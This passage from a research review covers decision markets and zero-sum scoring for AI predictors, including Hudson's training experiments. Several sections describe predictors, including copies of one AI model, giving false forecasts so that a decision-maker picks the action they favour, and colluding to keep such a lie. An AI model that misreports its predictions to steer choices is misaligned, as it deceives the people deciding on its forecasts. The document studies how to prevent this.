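Random decisions reveal nothing, so prices conditional on a random decision have no selection bias. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, making the decision by coin toss. Traders would bet on what happens in that case, and the decision-maker would use those prices to decide the rest of the time. In the chief executive example, the prices would be 70 and 75.

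This would sometimes impose a bad policy, so Hanson also proposes rejecting a random 5% of the changes that the decision-maker would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. It hardly helps in the chief executive example. If the board reverses 5% of its dismissals, the price conditional on her staying falls only from 100 to about 97, because most of the cases in which she stays are still in situation 1. The board would get useful information only if traders bet separately on the random reversals.

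Bets that rarely count also tie up money. With the dice, each contract counts only once in 72 times. A trader who pays 0.60 for a contract that is worth 0.70 when it counts therefore expects to gain only about 0.0014. If the market stays open for a year, the same 0.60 would earn 0.024 in a savings account at 4%, so few people would bother to correct the price.

Wang and Pfeiffer's securities solve both problems, although they designed them for a different purpose. Suppose the decision-maker flips the coin with the higher final price 99% of the time and the other coin 1% of the time. Before the reveal, a security on B landing heads is worth

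0.59 × 0.99 × (1/0.99) = 0.59.

If B always lands tails, the security pays nothing whether or not the decision-maker flips it. With refunds instead, the market would price B at about 0.99. Dividing the payout by the probability of the action corrects for selection just as it corrects for steering. A trader who spots a 0.10 error also expects to gain the full 0.10 per security, because each security's payout is larger when its action is less likely.

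This requires the decision-maker to use the true probabilities, which a board acting on secret information would not do. The decision-maker must also occasionally take the action that looks worse. Dynomight proved that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. If the market always cancels trades when the price is below a threshold, two traders who disagree only about the cancelled cases expect the same return as each other from any given bid, so no payment formula can make both of them bid their true beliefs.

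### Decision markets in use

Recent trials provide little evidence of how well decision markets choose. In 2025 Manifold's users played a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before the markets for that round opened. Each round had one market per move, on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. The users played the move with the highest price and cancelled the other two markets. They won 4–3, but players choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

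Hanson reported in 2025 that interest and activity in futarchy had risen sharply, and said he hoped to run laboratory experiments because theory alone can't answer every question. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) designed a network of linked prediction markets meant to help groups reason and decide together. They cite the manipulation Othman and Sandholm described as one reason it is hard to make decisions with markets, and report that their own system does not yet make decisions in a principled way.

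## Predictors with unequal knowledge, and the training experiments

People trade in decision markets because they know different things. The theorem that zero-sum scoring makes predictors honest instead assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. Hudson lists loosening this assumption among the next steps for the theory.

### An ignorant rival

Suppose one of two predictors knows both probabilities in the two-action example, while the other knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every action. The decision-maker averages the reports, takes the action with the higher average and rewards the predictors with the zero-sum log score.

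| Informed predictor's reports for A and B | Average for A | Average for B | Action taken | Its expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 0.5 | 0.375 | A | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 (false about A) | 0.35 | 0.375 | B | 0.131 |

The informed predictor can still benefit from the lie that benefited a single predictor when its rival is ignorant and reports 0.5. That report gets a log score of −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting the rival's score only adds a constant to the informed predictor's own score and leaves its incentives the same as with no rival.

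A partly informed rival can give a predictor a stronger incentive to steer the decision than it would have alone. Suppose a third action, C, succeeds with probability 0.45, and the rival correctly reports 0.5 for A but reports 0.1 for C. If the informed predictor reports 0.04 for A and an honest 0.45 for C, the average is 0.27 for A and 0.275 for C, so the decision-maker takes C. Under the zero-sum Brier score, the informed predictor's expected gain is 0.35², or 0.1225. A single predictor would gain only 0.0025 by steering from A to C, since their outcomes are almost equally uncertain. With unequal knowledge, a predictor steers towards the actions its rival misjudges most, whether or not they are easy to predict. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of two systems that predict how much a user will like a film. If one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*, the other gains by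 getting people to watch it.

A predictor that can act in the world can also create its own advantage. It could bribe the favourite in an election to drop out, then predict a win for someone else. Zero-sum scoring doesn't prevent this, because the other predictors don't know about the bribe.

### How the optimistic rule treats mistakes

The informed predictor got B chosen by lowering the average for A. It can't do this under the optimistic rule, because the ignorant rival's report of 0.5 keeps A at 0.5. If ties go to A, the informed predictor can get B chosen only by reporting more than 0.5 for B, which is less accurate than its rival's report.

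However, the optimistic rule favours any action that a predictor overrates. If the rival reports 0.6 for B, the decision-maker takes B even when the informed predictor honestly reports 0.25. The informed predictor expects to gain 0.1225 from the rival's mistake, so it has no reason to prevent the choice. With shared knowledge, the rival would correct its report, but here it lacks the information to do so.

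Long lists of actions make this worse. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and 100 other actions with probability 0.4 each. Two honest predictors know this, except that for each of the other actions, each predictor has an independent 1% chance of mistakenly believing the probability is 0.55. Under the optimistic rule, a single mistake displaces A, and this happens 87% of the time. Under averaging, A is displaced only if both predictors are wrong about the same action, which happens about 1% of the time.

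Predictors may often be wrong about unpromising actions. Oesterheld points out that someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream and mud will not choose the mud, so a predictor has little reason to think about what eating it would be like. The decision-maker therefore faces a trade-off. Averaging the predictions reduces the effect of honest mistakes but lets an informed predictor steer the choice, while the optimistic rule prevents that kind of steering but leads the decision-maker to act on the mistakes.

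### What an action's being chosen reveals

Another difficulty is that the choice carries information about what the other predictors reported. Suppose both predictors know that A succeeds with probability 0.5. A new action, D, succeeds with probability 0.7 or 0.2, with equal chance of each. Predictor 2 knows which probability is correct, but Predictor 1 doesn't, so its honest report for D is 0.45.

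If both predictors are honest and the decision-maker averages their reports, the average for D is 0.575 in the good case and 0.325 in the bad one. The decision-maker takes D only in the good case, so predictor 1's report for D is scored only when the true probability is 0.7. Under the zero-sum Brier score, predictor 1 then loses 0.0625 by reporting 0.45 and nothing by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.7 also leaves the choice unchanged, so predictor 1 does better by reporting a number it doesn't believe.

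That report gives predictor 2 a reason to lie. In the bad case, predictor 1's report for D is wrong by 0.5, so predictor 2 gains 0.25 if the decision-maker takes D. Predictor 2 can make this happen by reporting 0.3 for A, which lowers the average for A to 0.4, below the 0.45 for D. The decision-maker then takes D, which succeeds only 20% of the time.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and decision rule that would make predictors with private information honest, and now doubts that such a pair exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit on what several privately informed advisers can reveal also gives reason to doubt it. Splitting the work between a recommender and a forecaster can work despite unequal knowledge, but it requires the decision-maker to assign a value to the outcome.

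Hudson conjectures a weaker result. Suppose the predictors start with the same beliefs, receive private information and then repeatedly make public predictions. Hudson expects that, under some scoring rule and decision rule, their predictions would converge on what they would believe if they pooled their information. The conjecture is modeled on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree.

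Predictors can agree without having pooled their information. Suppose an action succeeds only if two fair coins match, and each of two predictors sees a different coin. Each honestly reports 0.5, however many times they exchange reports, although the two coins together determine the outcome. This is a special case that depends on the coins being fair. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, a predictor that sees heads reports 0.6 and one that sees tails reports 0.4, so the first honest report reveals how that predictor's coin landed. Strategic reporting is a harder problem, since a predictor might mislead its rivals in early rounds, as traders who trade more than once can in a decision market.

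### Copies of one model

The theorem assumes that rival predictors have the same knowledge and that each treats the other's report as fixed. Two copies of an AI model meet the first assumption. They meet the second if they follow causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes, because one copy's report doesn't cause the other's, even if the two are certain to be identical. Hudson regards it as an open problem to make models reason this way and keep them from changing.

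The earlier discussion of collusion covered a copy that is certain its rival will match it. A copy may also be unsure. Take the earlier agreement to report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, with a private gain of 0.05 for each copy if the decision-maker takes B. One copy considers correcting its report for A to 0.5 under the optimistic rule, and believes with probability m that its twin will make the same correction. It gives up the 0.05 in either case and wins 0.09 only if the twin doesn't match it, so it makes the correction only if

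(1 − m) × 0.09 > 0.05.

The lie therefore survives if m is above about 0.44. Without any private interest, the correction is worthwhile for every m below one.

Recent experiments suggest that language models take similarity into account. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling a model how similar its co-player is can lead it to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about decision theory, where two random responders would agree about 34% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that most of the 16 models it tests in games cooperate with themselves at least as much as with other models. Two players with the same cooperative habits will often cooperate even if neither recognises the other as a copy. In zero-sum prediction, unlike in these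 games, copies have nothing to gain jointly unless they want something besides their score.

Copies could also help in the simulated market that Garrabrant described. Traders compete for a fixed pool of wealth, but the richest trader with a particular piece of knowledge has no equally informed rival and can still profit by steering the choice. Splitting each trader into two with the same knowledge, and making the pair's combined earnings zero, would remove that profit but would not make the prices of rejected actions accurate.

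### Perturbed inputs and joint training

Another proposal is to give two instances of one model slightly different inputs. If the model predicts film ratings from 1,000 of a user's past ratings, each instance could see a version with ten ratings changed at random. Neither instance would then have a predictable advantage. This assumes that an instance can't tell whether its input is the less damaged one. Hudson also worries that a small change in the input could cause a sudden jump in a prediction, and that a model expecting this would distort its reports. Perturbed inputs also don't settle how the instances reason about each other, because two instances with nearly the same input can still expect nearly the same report.

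A third option is to train two models side by side from the same starting level, in the hope that competition closes any gap in knowledge that opens between them. The models can make different mistakes, so this works only if the gaps stay small. Sharing weights between the models, or using an earlier snapshot of one as the other, would save money and keep their knowledge similar. Hudson notes that nobody knows how small the gaps have to be.

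In the two-action example, suppose the decision-maker averages the reports, scores the predictors with the zero-sum Brier score and takes the worse-looking action with probability ε. Against a rival that reports 0.5 for both actions, steering benefits a predictor only when ε is below about 0.38, the same threshold as for a single predictor. If the rival's only mistake is to report 0.3 for B instead of 0.25, the threshold falls to about 0.012, because getting B chosen now requires a report below about 0.05 for A and the gain from getting B chosen is only 0.0025. Rare tests can therefore deter steering when the gaps are small, though without any tests even a tiny gap makes it worthwhile.

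Hudson also considers the hope that equally capable models will end up with similar beliefs without any special arrangement. Working out where a rival is weaker might then take more effort than it is worth. Hudson would accept this as a stopgap but does not expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

### Hudson's training experiments

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes for each context and action, and a second network learned to predict them. The decision-maker had randomly generated preferences and chose by a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance but makes actions with higher predicted utility more likely.

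The predictor minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed. If π(a) is the probability of taking action a and ℓ(a) is the expected loss on its prediction, the overall expected loss is the sum of π(a) × ℓ(a) over all actions. Changing a prediction alters both ℓ(a), which creates an incentive to be accurate, and the probabilities π, which creates an incentive to steer the choice. Training normally uses only the first effect. Hudson also passed the gradient, which is used to update the network, through the choice, so the network could learn from both effects.

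This can go wrong in the two-action example. Suppose the softmax rule gives each action a weight of e^(10p), where p is the action's predicted chance of success, and the network already outputs 0.25 for B.

| Report for A | Chance of taking A | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (honest) | 92% | 0.683 |
| 0.465 | 90% | 0.682 |
| 0.26 | 52% | 0.700 |
| 0.065 | 14% | 0.676 |

The loss peaks at 0.26, with a dip on either side. If the network's initial report for A is above the peak, gradient descent moves the report to about 0.465, which is nearly honest. If the initial report is below the peak, it ends at about 0.065, where the loss is even lower than at 0.465. The worse the prediction for A, the more the network gains from avoiding A, and the less often it gets data that would correct the prediction. Hudson describes the same compounding in the experiment.

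The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- **No intervention.** The network minimised its own loss.
- **An identical rival.** The network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made exactly the same predictions.
- **A dropout rival.** Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, produced two slightly different predictions from the same model. Each prediction then competed against the other.

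All three used dropout, so only the objective differed. Without intervention, the network became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving when it fell. With either kind of rival, both measures of accuracy kept improving, and so did utility. The differences between each kind of rival and no intervention were statistically significant.

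The success of the identical rival follows almost directly from the algebra. Its loss equals the network's on every action, so the difference is zero whichever action the decision-maker takes, and the network gains nothing by steering the choice. Training is then nearly the same as ordinary training that ignores the effect on the choice. The dropout rival is a more informative test because its predictions differ from the network's.

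Hudson treats the dropout result as evidence that different information doesn't lead to dishonesty, but it is weak evidence about private information. Dropout creates random differences that give neither prediction a lasting advantage, whereas the rival without the private information is always the worse predictor.

### Removing steering that a model has learned

The second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson trained it further with an identical rival, with a dropout rival, or with the gradient through the choice removed. Training with the identical rival gave much the same results as removing the gradient, as expected from the algebra. With the dropout rival, steering fell faster, and accuracy and utility levelled off at higher values. This advantage was statistically significant over removing the gradient but not over the identical rival.

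The example above suggests why recovery can be slow. At a report of 0.065, the decision-maker takes A only 14% of the time, so accuracy on A has little weight in training. Now suppose dropout produces reports of 0.08 and 0.05 for A. The first is closer to the truth and outscores the second whenever the decision-maker takes A. Raising it therefore improves its expected score by making A more likely to be taken, as well as by making the report more accurate. In this example, the added effect makes the training pressure towards the truth about a third stronger. Hudson similarly suggests that small differences between predictions free a stuck network by creating an incentive to get the more accurate prediction's action chosen. In the 2024 version of the paper, Hudson instead suggested that the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions. The two explanations are compatible, and Hudson offers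 both as speculation.

The results changed little when Hudson varied the set-up in five ways:

- averaging the predictions instead of using the optimistic rule
- choosing only among actions with above-median expected utility
- using the Brier score instead of the log score
- comparing more than two predictions
- training the network on historical data first

These checks make it unlikely that one design choice produced the results, but they all use the same small environment.

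### What passing gradients through the choice shows

The experiments show that a network learns to steer when its training signal includes the benefits of steering, and that a zero-sum objective can remove those benefits. They don't show that ordinary training produces steering. Developers rarely know how a small change in a prediction would change a person's decision, so they usually can't calculate the part of the gradient that rewards steering. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, studies training that omits this part when a single prediction influences its own outcome. Such training leads to accurate predictions rather than the best-scoring ones.

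Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise: search over possible predictions, selection by track record, habits carried over from historical data, and training methods that don't use gradients.

Selecting models by their scores can favor one that steers the decision, even if no model understands its own influence. In the two-action example, an honest model averages a log score of −0.693, while one that happens to report 0.2 for A averages −0.562. Choosing the model with the higher average therefore keeps the one that steers the decision-maker away from A. If the two models instead compete directly under the optimistic rule, the decision-maker takes A and the honest model wins by 0.223 on average.

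Hudson considers search both the most likely route and the most dangerous. Hudson gives the proofs more weight than the experiments because the theory is meant for models that pursue goals more deliberately than those available at the time. For practical training, Hudson suggests mixing in many artificial decisions made by simple AI systems. A model might then learn not to steer in those artificial cases but still steer elsewhere, although Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural lesson.

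### Tests on synthetic data

Boeken and colleagues simulated small samples using the two-action example and the partly random rule under which reporting 0.4 for both actions had beaten honest reporting. The false forecast was 0.7 for A and 0.45 for B. The decision-maker takes A five sixths of the time under both this forecast and the correct one, so the false forecast does not change how often each action is chosen. The simulations test the estimates but not whether a trained predictor would exploit them.

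The simpler estimate of the penalty, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, is biased upward in small samples, and this matters for steering. With ten observations split between A and B as in the simulation, a correct forecast gets an average penalty of about 0.041, as large as the true penalty of 0.04 for the false forecast. With 46 observations, the bias falls to about 0.01.

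The bias is also larger for uncertain actions, so a predictor would still prefer B to A under the simpler estimate. With ten observations, all of the same action, it would gain only about 0.006 by steering, compared with 0.0625 under the ordinary Brier score, and the corrected estimate removes this remaining gain.

### Tests on language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model learns to steer a choice through its conditional predictions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) applies the theory of performative prediction to language models whose outputs shape their later training data. It studies how to measure uncertainty about the stable point that repeated training approaches. At a stable point, a model gets no reward for its influence on the data.

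The closest experiment, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), trained GPT-OSS-120b to forecast events with five different strictly proper scores as rewards. Most of the trained versions improved on the original. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the log score gave the best log score and the best calibration. So rules that all make honesty optimal in theory can still produce different forecasters after limited training. The forecasts didn't influence the events, so the models had no opportunity to steer them.

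The training method is still relevant because it could reward steering without a gradient through anyone's choice. It belongs to a family of methods that sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a decision-maker acted on each sampled forecast separately, a forecast that led to B would score −0.562 on average and one that led to A would score −0.693, so training would reinforce the forecast that steered the decision-maker to B. Subtracting the group's average doesn't have the same effect as zero-sum scoring, because the forecasts would be scored on different actions. To remove the reward for steering, the developers would have to act once and score every forecast in the group on that outcome.
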